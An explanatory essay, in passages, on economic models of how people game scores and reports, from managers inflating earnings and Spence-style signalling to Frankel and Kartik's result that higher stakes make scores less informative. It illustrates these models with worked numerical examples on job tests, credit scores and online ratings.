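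In the model, a company's value is the sum of its assets and the manager's talent. Investors price the whole, while employers want to know only about talent. The manager gains z_P for each pound on the price and z_T for each unit by which employers raise their estimate of her talent, and nobody else knows either number. With c set at 1, her bias is z_Pβ_P + z_Tβ_T, and the two weights are

β_P = σ_v² / (σ_v² + β_P²σ_P² + β_T²σ_T²)

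β_T = σ_θ² / (σ_v² + β_P²σ_P² + β_T²σ_T²)

where σ_P and σ_T are the standard deviations of z_P and z_T, and σ_θ² is the variance of talent. The denominators are the same because both groups read the same report. If employers pay more attention to it, they add noise for investors, and the reverse is also true.

Suppose the assets have a variance of 1, talent has a variance of 0.25, z_P has a standard deviation of 1 and z_T has a standard deviation of 10. Outsiders then know far less about the manager's career motives than about her financial ones. Investors give the report a weight of 0.5, and employers give it a weight of only 0.1. But the bias due to career motives has a variance of 1, while the bias due to financial motives has a variance of 0.25. If she had no career motives, investors would give the report a weight of 0.71.

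In this model, investors who know less about a company can rely less on its report. In the simpler models they always rely more on it, because they have more to learn from it. If talent did not vary, investors would put a weight of 0.68 on the report. That weight falls to 0.50 when the variance of talent is 0.25, and to 0.37 when it is 1, because employers start to take the report seriously and managers start inflating it to impress them. The draft proves that this reversal requires σ_T² to be more than three times σ_P², and that it happens only over a middle range of uncertainty about talent.

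The draft applies this to accounting standards. The International Accounting Standards Board wants accounts to show how well management has used a company's resources, because investors care about that. If companies instead reported only on their assets, employers would learn nothing about managers' talent and would ignore the accounts. In the example, prices would then reflect about 55% of the variation in company value, up from 50%, although the accounts would leave out something investors want to know. This gain depends on how badly outsiders misjudge career motives. If the standard deviation of z_T were 5 instead of 10, prices would reflect 62% of the variation with the full report, and limiting the report to assets would make them less informative.

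In their published version, Feller and Schafer show that separate disclosures about the manager's talent, a milder remedy, can reduce the damage. These disclosures may be more useful when managers can manipulate them more easily, a result that seems to have surprised them. The 2019 draft extends the model to any number of readers, such as rating agencies, competitors and public authorities. Each extra reader who has an interest in part of the company's value, and whose influence over the manager is uncertain, lowers the weight investors put on the report.

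### Companies that report one after another

Many companies in an industry publish their results days or weeks apart, so a manager can read a rival's report before she finishes her own. *Sequential Reporting Bias* (Aghamolla, Guttman and Petrov, 2022) models two companies whose values are correlated. Each manager has imperfect private information about her own company. Investors know how strongly each manager wants a higher share price, but they do not know the size of a private adjustment she makes to her figures, for example to satisfy an auditor.

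The manager who reports second learns something about her own company from the first report, so she relies less on her private information. This may improve her estimate, but investors have already seen the first report and want to know what she alone knows. Her report now contains less private information relative to her hidden adjustment. Investors therefore give more weight to the first report, which gives the first manager a stronger incentive to inflate it. Aghamolla, Guttman and Petrov prove that the first manager always adds more bias than she would if both companies reported at once. The second manager may add more or less, depending on how easily investors can see through her adjustment.

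The leader's extra inflation does not by itself harm investors. Unlike the bias in Fischer and Verrecchia's model, it is the same whatever her private adjustment, so investors can subtract it. Investors lose information in the second report, where the manager replaces some of what she knows with what everybody has already read.

The result holds for any two companies whose values are correlated, but the effect may be small. If every variance in the model is 1 and the two companies' values have a correlation of 0.9, the leader inflates by only about 1% more than she would under simultaneous reporting. The share of the variation in the second company's value that prices reflect falls from 26% to 25%.

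### What the equation for β depends on

Fischer and Verrecchia's pricing rule is a straight line because they assume normal distributions throughout and a company value that rises in proportion to earnings. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that the relation between price and earnings can be S-shaped, with large surprises moving the price less per pound of surprise than small ones. A manager's reward for inflating her earnings, and therefore how much she inflates them, would then depend on the level of those earnings. They fit a version of the model that allows for this and estimate that investors' uncertainty about managers' objectives is generally small.

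The result in the top row of the table, that investors who know z recover everything, also depends on straight-line pricing. The 2019 draft of *Deceiving Two Masters* notes that a 2006 analysis by Guttman, Kadan and Kandel found other equilibria, in which some managers with different earnings issue the same report. Investors then cannot work out the bias even when they know what managers want. Similar bunching occurs near the top of the scale in Kartik's model of lying.

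Fischer and Verrecchia's model also covers only a single period, so the cost cb²/2 has to represent all later consequences, and investors see no later report. In Stein's model, inflating this year's earnings lowers next year's, so a patient investor might eventually detect the inflation.

Finally, the model assumes that z is unrelated to how well the company is doing. In practice, a manager whose company is failing may be keener to prop up its share price. Suppose that in the worked example z and the company's value have a correlation of −0.5. Weak companies then inflate their earnings more, as in the job test where only the weaker pair prepared, and R² falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the correlation is +0.5, perhaps because managers of successful companies hold more shares, R² rises to 0.75. Investors put a weight of 0.5 on reported earnings in all three cases, so a researcher who measured only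 how strongly prices respond to earnings would see no difference.

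## The second view in general: one score, two hidden traits

Fischer and Verrecchia's argument applies beyond accounting. Any score can lose information in the same way if people differ in both quality and how much they inflate the score, and observers see neither. By contrast, in an older model where people differ in only one hidden trait, the observer learns that trait exactly.

### Workers who differ only in ability

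In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described workers who know how productive they are and employers who do not. Education takes effort or money, but less for able workers than for others. Able workers therefore get more education, and employers can use it to identify them even if it teaches nothing useful for work. *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the example of product endorsements, which work the same way because a good product can usually get one more easily than a bad product can.

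In the textbook version, a worker has productivity θ, and a units of education cost her a/θ. Competing employers pay her what they think she will produce. Suppose they believe that a worker with education a has productivity √(2a). She then chooses a to maximize √(2a) − a/θ. One more unit of education adds 1/√(2a) to her wage and costs her 1/θ, so she stops where the two are equal, at a = θ²/2. At that level √(2a) equals θ, so the employers' belief is correct.

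| Productivity | Education | Cost of education | Wage | Wage minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

No worker gains by copying another's amount of education. If the worker with a productivity of 4 studied as much as the one above her, she would earn 6, but the education would cost her 18/4 = 4.5 and leave her with 1.5. If she studied as little as the one below her, she would earn 2, spend 0.5 and again have 1.5 left.

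This works because education is less burdensome for the more productive worker at every level. A curve through all the combinations of education and wage that a worker likes equally well has slope 1/θ. The more productive worker's curves are therefore always flatter, and the curves of any two workers cross only once. Economists call this condition *single crossing*. Frankel and Kartik (2021) point out that it allows an equilibrium in which the observer judges everyone correctly, and that the observer could not be more accurate even by committing to another rule in advance.

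Education is a score here, and everyone's natural score is zero, because nobody would get an education if they didn't need to impress an employer. All the differences between workers' scores therefore come from gaming. These differences are large, from 2 to 18 in the table, but they don't make the score less informative, because the trait that makes gaming easier is the one employers want to know about.

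### What the signal costs

Employers learn workers' true productivity in this model, but at the workers' expense. With only two kinds of worker, the model doesn't determine how large that expense is. Spence's condition allows infinitely many equilibria with perfect information, according to LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009). Suppose half the workers have a productivity of 1 and pay 1 for a unit of education, and the others have a productivity of 2 and pay ½. Employers could pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units and 1 to everyone else, and only the more productive workers would choose to qualify. Any other threshold between 1 and 2 would also work, so a more productive worker could spend anywhere from a quarter to a half of her wage on education, depending on the threshold employers use.

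A continuous range of abilities removes this slack, because each worker has to distance herself from people only slightly less able. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate the price for that case. They measure waste as the share of a worker's gain from being recognised that she spends on the signal. In the table it is half for everyone. Their general formula is

waste = benefit elasticity / (benefit elasticity + strain elasticity)

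The benefit elasticity is the percentage by which a worker's reward rises when employers think her 1% more able. The strain elasticity is the percentage by which the strain of a given signal falls for someone 1% more able. Both are 1 in the textbook example. If pay rose with the square of perceived ability, waste would be two thirds. If the strain of education were instead inversely proportional to the square of ability, and pay stayed as in the textbook example, waste would be one third.

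Neither the stakes nor the difficulty of the signal appears in the formula. If wages doubled, the worker with a productivity of 4 would buy 16 units of education instead of 8 and spend 4 out of a wage of 8, which is still half. If a units of education cost a²/θ instead of a/θ, she would buy about 2.8 units and still spend 2. She needs to spend a certain amount to set herself apart, and the difficulty only changes how much education that amount buys. Both results require the cost to be the product of two parts, one that depends on the signal and one that depends on the person.

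Frankel and Kartik apply this to the argument over American admissions tests, where some people want shorter and easier tests to spare students stress and others want harder ones to restore selectivity. In the model, neither change reduces the share that students waste, but a test that gave able students a larger relative advantage would, and so would less competition. Waste is (N − 1)/N when N candidates compete for one place, abilities are spread evenly and the strain elasticity is 1, so it is 50% with two candidates and 90% with ten.

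Whether the information is worth the resources spent on signalling depends on how employers use it. In one version of the model, firms invest more in workers they believe to be better, so information about ability raises output. With both elasticities equal to 2, signalling uses up half of this gain. Workers would then be better off without signals, with employers treating everyone as average, unless the standard deviation of ability exceeds its mean.

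According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, the conclusion about difficulty may fail if students differ in test-taking aptitude as well as in underlying ability.

### Adding gaming ability

This second trait is the subject of Frankel and Kartik's earlier work. In their leading example, in the form used here, the payoff of a person with natural score η, gaming ability γ and score x is

s · η̂(x) − (x − η)² / (2γ)

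where η̂(x) is the observer's estimate of her natural score when she scores x. The first term is her stakes multiplied by that estimate. The second is the cost of moving her score away from its natural level, which is small for small changes, rises faster and faster, and is lower for people with more gaming ability. (Frankel and Kartik leave out the 2 in one summary of the model, which only changes the units of γ.)

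Suppose the observer's estimate is a straight line, η̂(x) = α + βx. One more point on the score then gains her sβ. It costs her (x − η)/γ, the slope of the second term. She stops where the two are equal:

(x − η)/γ = sβ, and so x = η + sβγ

She adds the same number of points whatever her natural score. If γ is the same for everybody, the observer subtracts sβγ from each score and has the natural scores back, as Holmström's employers and Stein's investors do. If γ varies independently of η and both follow bell curves, the weight that the observer settles on satisfies

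β = σ_η² / (σ_η² + s²β²σ_γ²)

where σ_η² and σ_γ² are the variances of the two traits. This is the equation for company earnings without accounting error, with sσ_γ in the place of σ_z/c.

Take a firm whose applicants have an average natural score of 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and an average gaming ability of 15 with a standard deviation of 5. Let s be 1. The equation gives β = 0.8, so an applicant adds 0.8γ points and the average score is 72. Here are four of the applicants who score 80:

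| Natural score | Gaming ability | Points added | Score | Firm's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 66.4 |
| 68 | 15 | 12 | 80 | 66.4 |
| 64 | 20 | 16 | 80 | 66.4 |
| 60 | 25 | 20 | 80 | 66.4 |

Applicants who score 80, which is 8 points above average, have natural scores that average 6.4 points above the mean. Their gaming ability averages 2 above the mean, which accounts for the other 1.6 points. High scorers as a group are both better and more skilled at gaming than the rest. The firm is right on average about applicants who score 80, and R² is 0.8, but it underrates the first applicant by 5.6 points and overrates the last by 6.4.

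### Why single crossing fails

One applicant has a natural score of 72 and a gaming ability of 10, and another has 64 and 20. At a score of 75, one more point takes the first applicant 3/10 = 0.3 units of effort and the second 11/20 = 0.55, so it is easier for the applicant with the higher natural score. At a score of 90, it takes the first 18/10 = 1.8 and the second 26/20 = 1.3, so it is easier for the one with more gaming ability. The order reverses at 80, where one more point takes each of them 0.8 units of effort. Both stop there because a point is worth 0.8 to them.

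In Spence's model, an employer can always require enough education that only the better worker will want to get it. Here, a higher bar drives away the better applicant first. A low bar favours her, but many worse applicants with average gaming ability can clear it too.

Replacing the straight line with a curve would not help. Suppose the firm's estimate follows some smooth curve that rises by β(x) for each extra point near a score of x. Everyone who settles on x then has a natural score η and gaming ability γ that satisfy η = x − sβ(x)γ. Two people with the same score but different gaming abilities must therefore have different natural scores, unless β(x) is zero. So if gaming ability varies freely, the firm can recover natural scores exactly only by not responding to scores at all, and then nobody has a reason to game. But applicants know that a firm receiving honest scores would want to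 use them, which gives them a reason to game again.

An observer cannot read quality directly from the score because gaming ability also affects it. People often explain this by saying that one number cannot carry two pieces of information. That is true but incomplete, since the observer wants to know only quality, and a score could in principle reveal quality while hiding gaming ability.

Gaming is also costly, as signalling is for Spence's workers. In the example it costs the average applicant 0.8² × 15/2 = 4.8, measured in points on the firm's estimate, and the average estimate remains 60. If nobody had any reason to push up the score, Spence's workers would buy no education and employers would learn nothing about them, whereas the firm's applicants would all hand in their natural scores and the firm would learn everything at no cost.

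### What gaming ability can be

The payoff above makes sense only if γ is positive. For someone with a γ of −2, the cost term becomes a reward that grows as her score moves further from its natural level, so she would push it without limit. The formula x = η + sβγ gives a score 1.6 points below her natural level, which is her worst possible choice.

A bell curve has no lower end, so it always includes some people with γ below zero. With a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, they are about one applicant in 740, which is easy to ignore. With a mean of 5, they would be one in six. The model uses a bell curve because it makes the observer's best estimate a straight line. Frankel and Kartik note that the straight-line equilibrium also holds for a wider family called elliptical distributions, in which equally likely combinations of the two traits form ellipses. One member of the family spreads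 people evenly over the inside of an ellipse and can keep every γ above zero. With other distributions the best estimate usually curves, so a point is worth more at some scores than at others and the formula fails. People who differ in natural score still share the same score, because the argument about smooth rules did not need a straight line.

There are other ways to arrive at the same response, and they change what γ means.

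| What γ measures | Payoff |
|---|---|
| How cheaply she can inflate her score | s · η̂(x) − (x − η)²/(2γ) |
| How much she wants the observer to think well of her | γs · η̂(x) − (x − η)²/2 |
| How far her effort goes | s · η̂(x) − e²/2, where x = η + e√γ |

All three lead to x = η + sβγ. The second has the same form as Fischer and Verrecchia's model, and a negative γ makes sense there, as with the manager who wants a low share price before her options are granted. Frankel and Kartik give the third, in which the applicant chooses an effort e, η is her baseline talent, and effort raises some people's scores more than others'.

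### What exactly is lost

Unequal gaming is not enough to destroy information, as Spence's workers show. To see what is, split gaming ability into a part that moves in step with the natural score and a part that doesn't:

γ = g + kη + u

where g and k are the same for everyone and u is unrelated to η. The score becomes

x = sβg + (1 + sβk)η + sβu

The observer can subtract the first term, which is the same for everyone. The second is the natural score, stretched or squeezed, and the observer can undo this rescaling. Only the third term is noise. So if k is zero or positive, gaming reduces the observer's information exactly to the extent that people with the same natural score differ in gaming ability in ways the observer cannot see.

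Suppose k is 0.5, u is zero for everybody, and s is 1. The weight settles at about 0.73. A 10-point gap between two natural scores becomes a 13.7-point gap in the scores the firm sees, and the firm recovers the 10 points when it multiplies by 0.73. Better applicants game more, and R² is 1. A negative k narrows the gap instead, as in the job test where only the weaker pair prepared. If 1 + sβk reaches zero, the scores of good and bad applicants no longer differ.

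A second test can help the firm deal with u, but applicants can also game the rule that combines the scores. Suppose the second test measures the same natural score but is twice as easy to game, and an applicant adds 4 points to the first and 8 to the second, scoring 64 and 68. The firm can double the first score and subtract the second to get 60, her natural score. But once applicants know this rule, they will push up the first score and hold down the second, because both changes raise the firm's estimate.

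The same thing happens with any other weights. People game each test in proportion to the weight the firm gives it, so gaming changes the estimate in proportion to the square of that weight and never lowers it. The effects on the two tests therefore cannot cancel out, and no stable pair of weights isolates the natural score. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) also models several measures, and a person's natural score and gaming ability can differ from one measure to the next, so every new measure adds new unknowns.

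### Favouritism and generosity

Frankel and Kartik trace the framework to a 1996 model of favouritism by Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel. In that model, a firm wants to motivate its workers and find out who suits the job, but it relies on an intermediary, such as a supervisor, who has favourites. The supervisor's report corresponds to the score, the worker's fit for the job to the natural score, and the supervisor's liking for the worker to gaming ability. The supervisor rather than the worker inflates the score, and the worker may not know it.

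Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor's liking for a worker runs from −5 to 5, and that she shades each report by her liking multiplied by the report's weight in setting pay. Favouritism then moves reports by up to one point in either direction at a weight of 0.2, and by up to four at 0.8. A firm that ties pay closely to reports gives its workers a stronger reason to try hard, but it learns less about who fits the job. Frankel and Kartik's observer wants only accuracy, so it has no need to keep the weight high to motivate effort.

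Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole applied the same kind of equations to generosity in 2006. People give because they care about the cause and about what others think of them, and they differ in both. Suppose two people each give £100 at a public dinner, but one would have given £90 anonymously and the other £30. The guests see identical cheques, so they judge the two equally generous, at a level somewhere in between.

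The gaming does some good here, because the charity received an extra £80 from the two donors. Frankel and Kartik mention prosocial behaviour as a case in which signalling can increase benefits to other people, which their measure of waste leaves out. The gaming also makes the cheques a worse guide to the donors' character, but that matters only to someone who wants to use them to judge it, perhaps to choose a trustee.

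## Why higher stakes can make a score say less

With stakes of 1, the firm's job test had an R² of 0.8. Suppose the firm was hiring for a few weeks' work then, and now uses the same test to fill permanent posts, so applicants gain 3.2 times as much when the firm thinks better of them. Their natural scores and gaming abilities are the same as before, but once everyone has adjusted, R² falls to 0.5.

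### The ratio that sets the loss

In the equation for β, which Fischer and Verrecchia's model of company earnings shares with the general model, the stakes matter only in combination with how much people differ. One ratio captures this:

k = sσ_γ / σ_η

It is the spread of gaming ability, multiplied by the stakes, relative to the spread of natural scores. If the two traits are unrelated, the equation becomes

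k²β³ + β = 1

and R² is equal to β. The firm's applicants have gaming abilities with a standard deviation of 5 and natural scores with a standard deviation of 8, so k is 0.625 when the stakes are 1. The table shows what happens as the stakes rise.

| Stakes (s) | k | Weight on the score, and R² | Average points added | Standard deviation of points added | Firm's typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
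| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.80 | 12 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 16 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 3.2 | 2 | 0.50 | 24 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.20 | 48 | 16 | 7.2 |

The typical error is the standard deviation of the gap between an applicant's natural score and the firm's estimate of it. It would be 8 points without a test, so the test is barely worth running at stakes of 16.

Frankel and Kartik treat k as a measure of how susceptible a decision is to manipulation. It doubles if the stakes double, if the spread of gaming ability doubles, or if the spread of natural scores halves. The spread of natural scores can shrink even if the test stays the same. If the firm first rejects weak and overqualified applicants based on their CVs, and the natural scores of the rest have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 8, k doubles to 1.25 and R² falls from 0.80 to 0.62, although the stakes are still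 1.

If applicants don't differ in gaming ability, k is zero and R² stays at 1 whatever the stakes. For example, if all the firm's applicants had a gaming ability of 15, then at stakes of 16 each would add 240 points to a test with no maximum score, and the firm would subtract 240 from every score.

### Why discounting the score does not repair it

Observers trust a score less when the stakes are higher, which limits the increase in gaming. If the firm kept its old weight of 0.8 after the stakes rose to 3.2, applicants would add 2.56 points for every unit of gaming ability, and R² would drop to 0.28. But the firm learns to give the score less weight, so each extra point is worth less to applicants and they add only 1.6 points per unit. Raising the stakes from 1 to 16 increases the average number of points added only fourfold.

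The discount cannot cancel the loss completely. Suppose it did, so that the points people added varied no more at high stakes than at low ones. The score would then be as informative as before, and the firm would go back to its old weight. But at the old weight and the higher stakes, applicants would add more points than they used to. So the weight has to fall, and the points people add still have to vary more. The equation gives the same answer when we rearrange it:

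(kβ)² = (1 − β) / β

kβ is the spread of the added points relative to the spread of natural scores. The right-hand side grows as β falls, so the two always move in opposite directions.

The loss slows as k grows. When k is large, β is roughly k to the power −2/3, so an eightfold rise in the stakes cuts R² to about a quarter of what it was.

### What the score reveals instead

As the score becomes less informative about quality, it becomes more informative about gaming ability. If the traits are unrelated and there is no other noise, any variation in scores that does not come from natural scores comes from gaming ability. The score therefore accounts for a share 1 − β of the variation in gaming ability, which is 20% at stakes of 1 and 80% at stakes of 16.

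When the stakes are 1, applicants who score one standard deviation above the average have natural scores that are on average 7.2 points above the mean and gaming ability that is 2.2 above. When the stakes are 16, their natural scores are 3.6 above and their gaming ability is 4.5 above. An observer looking for skilled gamers, such as an agency that improves websites' search rankings, would therefore do better to watch people when stakes are high.

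Higher stakes can also reverse the order of two applicants. The applicant with a natural score of 72 and a gaming ability of 10 tied at 80 points with the applicant whose natural score was 64 and gaming ability was 20. If the stakes are halved, they score about 77 and 73, so the applicant with the higher natural score is ahead. If the stakes rise to 3.2, they score 88 and 96. The firm then estimates their natural scores at 62 and 66 and hires the applicant whose natural score is actually lower.

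### How general the result is

These figures rely on bell curves and a straight-line estimate. Frankel and Kartik also prove a version for a wider class of payoffs,

V(η̂(x), s) − C(x; η, γ)

where V is what a person gains from the observer's estimate of her natural score, and C is what it costs her to reach the score x. Higher stakes have to make a good estimate more valuable to her. The condition on costs that does most of the work is the one that defeated single crossing, and higher stakes push people towards the high scores, where gaming ability counts for more than the natural score. Under assumptions of this kind, Frankel and Kartik show that the observer learns less about natural scores in equilibrium as the stakes rise.

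The strength of the claim that higher stakes make a score less informative depends on how the traits are distributed. Frankel and Kartik note that, with bell curves, putting more weight on the score makes it less informative for any decision that depends on the natural score. With other distributions, they claim only that the best straight-line estimate has a larger average error. In those cases, an observer with an unusual purpose, such as spotting the few very worst applicants, might not be worse off.

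The correlation between the two traits matters as well. The next table gives R² in equilibrium for three values of it.

| k | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

R² falls in every column, but at very different rates. When better applicants also tend to be better at gaming, gaming ability is a clue to the natural score, so R² never drops below the square of the correlation, which is 0.25 in the right-hand column. With a correlation of −0.5 and k at 10, the score is practically useless to the firm.

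If the correlation is zero or positive, there is only one equilibrium in which a higher score counts in a person's favour. With a strongly negative correlation there can be several, and a small change in the stakes can then have a large effect. Frankel and Kartik plot a case with three such equilibria, where the correlation is −0.99 and k is 0.24. The most informative has an R² of 0.99, but it no longer exists when k is 0.26, and the only one left has an R² of 0.31. Few real groups can have a correlation that extreme, but a score that has stayed informative as the stakes rose may still become much less informative at the next rise.

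### Showing the score to more people

A person's stakes are the total she can gain from a better score, across all the observers who use it. Each new observer therefore raises the stakes for everyone the score covers. Frankel and Kartik point out that this can make the score less informative for the observers who were already using it.

Suppose a bank is the only user of a credit score and k is 1, so R² for how reliably people repay is 0.68. Landlords then start asking for the same score, and a good one is worth as much to a borrower when she rents a flat as when she takes out a loan. The stakes double, k rises to 2, and R² falls to 0.50. The share of variation in its customers' reliability that the bank can't explain rises from 32% to 50%, although neither the customers nor the bank's methods have changed. The landlords have no reason to consider this effect on the bank when they decide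 to ask for the score.

The landlords do gain, since their R² rises from 0 to 0.50, the same as the bank's. If every observer wants to know the same thing and brings the same stakes, the sum of their R² values always rises when another observer joins, for the same reason that kβ always rises with k. The total is 0.68 with one observer, 1.00 with two and 2.00 with ten, though each of the ten has only 0.20. The harm is clearest when a newcomer matters a great deal to the person being scored but learns little of use. If repayment records turned out to contain no information about tenants but landlords kept asking for them out of habit, the bank would lose as much as before and nobody would gain.

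A similar effect occurs in Feller and Schafer's model of company reports, but there the harm comes from uncertainty about how much readers influence the manager. Here the landlords' opinion is worth the same known amount to every borrower, and the harm comes from borrowers responding to it unequally.

### Credit scores

American credit scores fit this account well in some respects. They summarise a person's borrowing record to predict repayment. *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (Rona-Tas, 2017) describes how car insurers now also use them to set premiums, landlords to choose tenants and employers to choose staff.

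People can also raise their credit scores without becoming more likely to repay. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes one method, called piggybacking. A credit card holder can name other people as authorised users, who may use the account but are not liable for the charges. For a fee, credit repair companies add a customer to a stranger's old, well-kept account. The customer never receives a card, but the account's good history appears on her record. By one estimate, a single such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment. Lenders cannot easily ignore these accounts, because the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 require them to consider accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse.

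Gaming ability here means having the money for the fee, knowing that the service exists and being willing to use it. A borrower would not pay a $600 fee for a better score that saved her only $400 on her loan. If the score would also spare her a $300 deposit on a flat, she might pay, and the bank would then have worse information about her because her landlord also uses the score. Another borrower with the same finances might never have heard of the service, and the bank could not tell the two apart.

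The estimate shows that gaming a credit score can be quick and that it works much better for some people than for others. It does not show that wider use has made the scores worse at predicting repayment. To test that, a researcher would have to compare their accuracy before and after new users arrived. Higher stakes could even help, because a borrower who knows that employers will see her record has one more reason to pay her bills on time. Frankel and Kartik's model leaves this out, since it treats everything people do to raise a score as pure gaming.

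Rona-Tas objects to the wider use of credit scores for other reasons. He argues that it spreads errors from one market into others and makes ratings more "performative", meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. For instance, someone turned down for a job because of a low score may find it harder to repay her debts. Such effects could make a score more accurate while doing more harm to the people it rates, and R² would not measure that harm.

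Some of the things people buy to improve their credit record can still give lenders useful information. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Mihaly and Jamison, 2019) reports a randomised study of credit builder loans, which people take out largely to establish a record of regular payments. On average, the loans changed neither people's chances of having a credit score nor the score itself. People who had no other loans did better, and people who were already repaying one did worse. Burke and colleagues conclude that the loans gave lenders valuable information, because the people who took them up tended to be better risks. A borrower has to make the payments herself, which is easier for reliable people, so a credit builder loan works more like Spence's education than like being added to a stranger's account.

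### When low stakes are a source of noise

So far, scores have been most informative when nothing depends on them. The model assumes that people with nothing to gain will produce their natural scores, but on a long and boring test some will guess, skip questions or stop early. Their results then depend on effort as well as ability.

Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), in two American high schools and four in Shanghai. They offered some students money for doing well, but told them only just before the test so that they had no time to study. The American students' scores improved substantially, while those of the Shanghai students did not. The Americans had evidently not been trying their hardest on the unpaid test, so anyone who used it to compare the two groups would have mistaken a difference in effort for part of a difference in ability. The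 experiment measured how much scores moved when money was at stake, but not whether the paid scores better predicted later results.

To add this to the model, let a person's natural score be what she would get by trying properly without any preparation, and let her slack be how far she falls short of it at zero stakes. If everyone had the same slack, the observer could add the same number of points back to every score, just as it subtracts equal gaming. Slack that differs between people and is unrelated to ability is noise. If it varies as much as natural scores do, R² at zero stakes is 0.5 instead of 1.

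Higher stakes reduce this noise by giving people a reason to try, but they also widen the differences in gaming. The table gives R² under two assumptions about how quickly slack disappears. In the middle column, any positive stakes eliminate slack, while in the right-hand column its variance halves each time k rises by 0.25.

| k | R² if any stakes remove all slack | R² if slack fades gradually |
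|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Either way, the score is most informative at modest stakes. At k = 2 it is no more informative than a test that nobody took seriously, and above 2 it is less informative.

When higher stakes remove all the slack, they improve the score as long as the points people add through gaming vary less than the slack did. For the firm's applicants, slack with a standard deviation of 8 points does as much harm as gaming does at stakes of 3.2. If the standard deviation of slack were only 4 points, R² at zero stakes would be 0.8, which is what the firm already gets at stakes of 1, and stakes above 1 would do more harm than good.

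Reyes and colleagues report that scores in Brazil became more informative when the stakes rose, but this finding does not by itself refute the muddling model. The old test may have had a lot of slack, or k may still have been small after the change. Gaming ability may also have been worth knowing about, which is a different claim with different consequences if the stakes rise again. A rise in R² from removing slack is a one-off gain, because no slack is left once everyone is trying.

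Slacking on a test may also be informative, since someone who gives up halfway through a low-stakes test may also give up on dull tasks at work. An employer who raises the stakes until everybody finishes the test loses that evidence.

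## The third view: skill at gaming is evidence of quality

Preparing for a hard exam takes months of planning and practice, and some skill at learning unfamiliar material. Colleges and most employers want people who can do this. If nothing depends on the exam, students have no reason to prepare, and colleges never find out who would have prepared well.

Reyes and colleagues suggest that gaming ability could reflect work ethic, grit or the capacity to learn, and that these traits may depend less on family background than low-stakes scores do. Higher stakes would then make scores fairer as well as more informative, although in Brazil Reyes and colleagues found only the gain in information.

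The argument is at least as strong in the workplace. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, a firm decides whom to trust with an important task by looking at each employee's last project. The result of that project depends on the employee's talent, effort and gaming ability, which here means how much each hour of effort adds. The firm would want to know this ability, because someone whose extra hours produced a lot last time will probably produce a lot next time.

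People who argue that good preparation is a good sign may mean that those who prepare well also tend to have high natural scores, which the observer wants. Or they may mean that the observer wants the ability to prepare for its own sake. Only the second argument gives an observer with an accurate test a reason to want gaming.

### When gaming ability goes with the natural score

Write the score as

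x = η + tγ

where t is the intensity of gaming, the number of points that one unit of gaming ability adds. In the earlier formula t was sβ, the stakes multiplied by the weight on the score. Let both traits have a variance of 1, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between them. An observer who wants to know the natural score then gets

R² = (1 + ρt)² / (1 + t² + 2ρt)

| Intensity of gaming (t) | R² if ρ = −0.5 | R² if ρ = 0 | R² if ρ = +0.5 |
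|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

A positive correlation makes the loss much smaller. At t = 1 the observer keeps three quarters of the information instead of half. But the top row, where there is no gaming, is still the best in every column, and Frankel and Kartik prove that this holds for any correlation short of perfect. Without gaming, the score is the natural score, so a clue to the natural score adds nothing.

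This result holds only if the ungamed score is free of error. Suppose luck on the day also has a variance of 1. With a correlation of 0.5, R² is 0.50 without gaming, rises to 0.57 when t is about 0.67, and falls back to 0.50 at t = 2. Gaming ability helps the observer a little here because it is a second clue to quality, which the test measures badly. If the correlation is zero, gaming makes a noisy test worse too.

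### When a high score is bad news

The left-hand column of the table falls to zero and then rises slightly. When t is above 2, the score is informative again, but only if the observer treats a higher score as a sign of lower quality.

Online sellers who buy fake reviews may have worse products than those who don't. Suppose the correlation between quality and gaming ability is −0.5 and the stakes are 3. If a sales platform ranks products strictly by their ratings, the weight is 1, so t is 3. A seller whose product is one unit better has, on average, half a unit less gaming ability, so gaming adds 1.5 units less to her rating. Her rating ends up half a unit lower than the worse product's. Frankel and Kartik note in their slides on the model that an observer who estimated quality from such data would give the score a negative weight.

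The platform cannot just reverse its ranking, because sellers would then stop buying reviews, ratings would again reflect quality, and the platform would want to reward high ratings again. With these numbers, if the platform always adopts the weight that fits its latest data, the weight goes from 1 to −0.07, then to 0.88, and eventually alternates between about 0.90 and −0.06. If the platform moves only a third of the way toward that weight at each revision, the weight settles at 0.38. High ratings then indicate higher quality on average, but R² is only 0.16.

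A negative correlation can also produce several equilibria. When the correlation is zero or positive, a larger weight on the score encourages gaming, which gives the observer a reason to lower the weight. When better people game less, a little gaming can instead give the observer a reason to raise the weight, because it pulls scores closer together and a one-point gap between two people then reflects a difference in quality of more than one point. The larger weight encourages more gaming, which pulls scores closer still.

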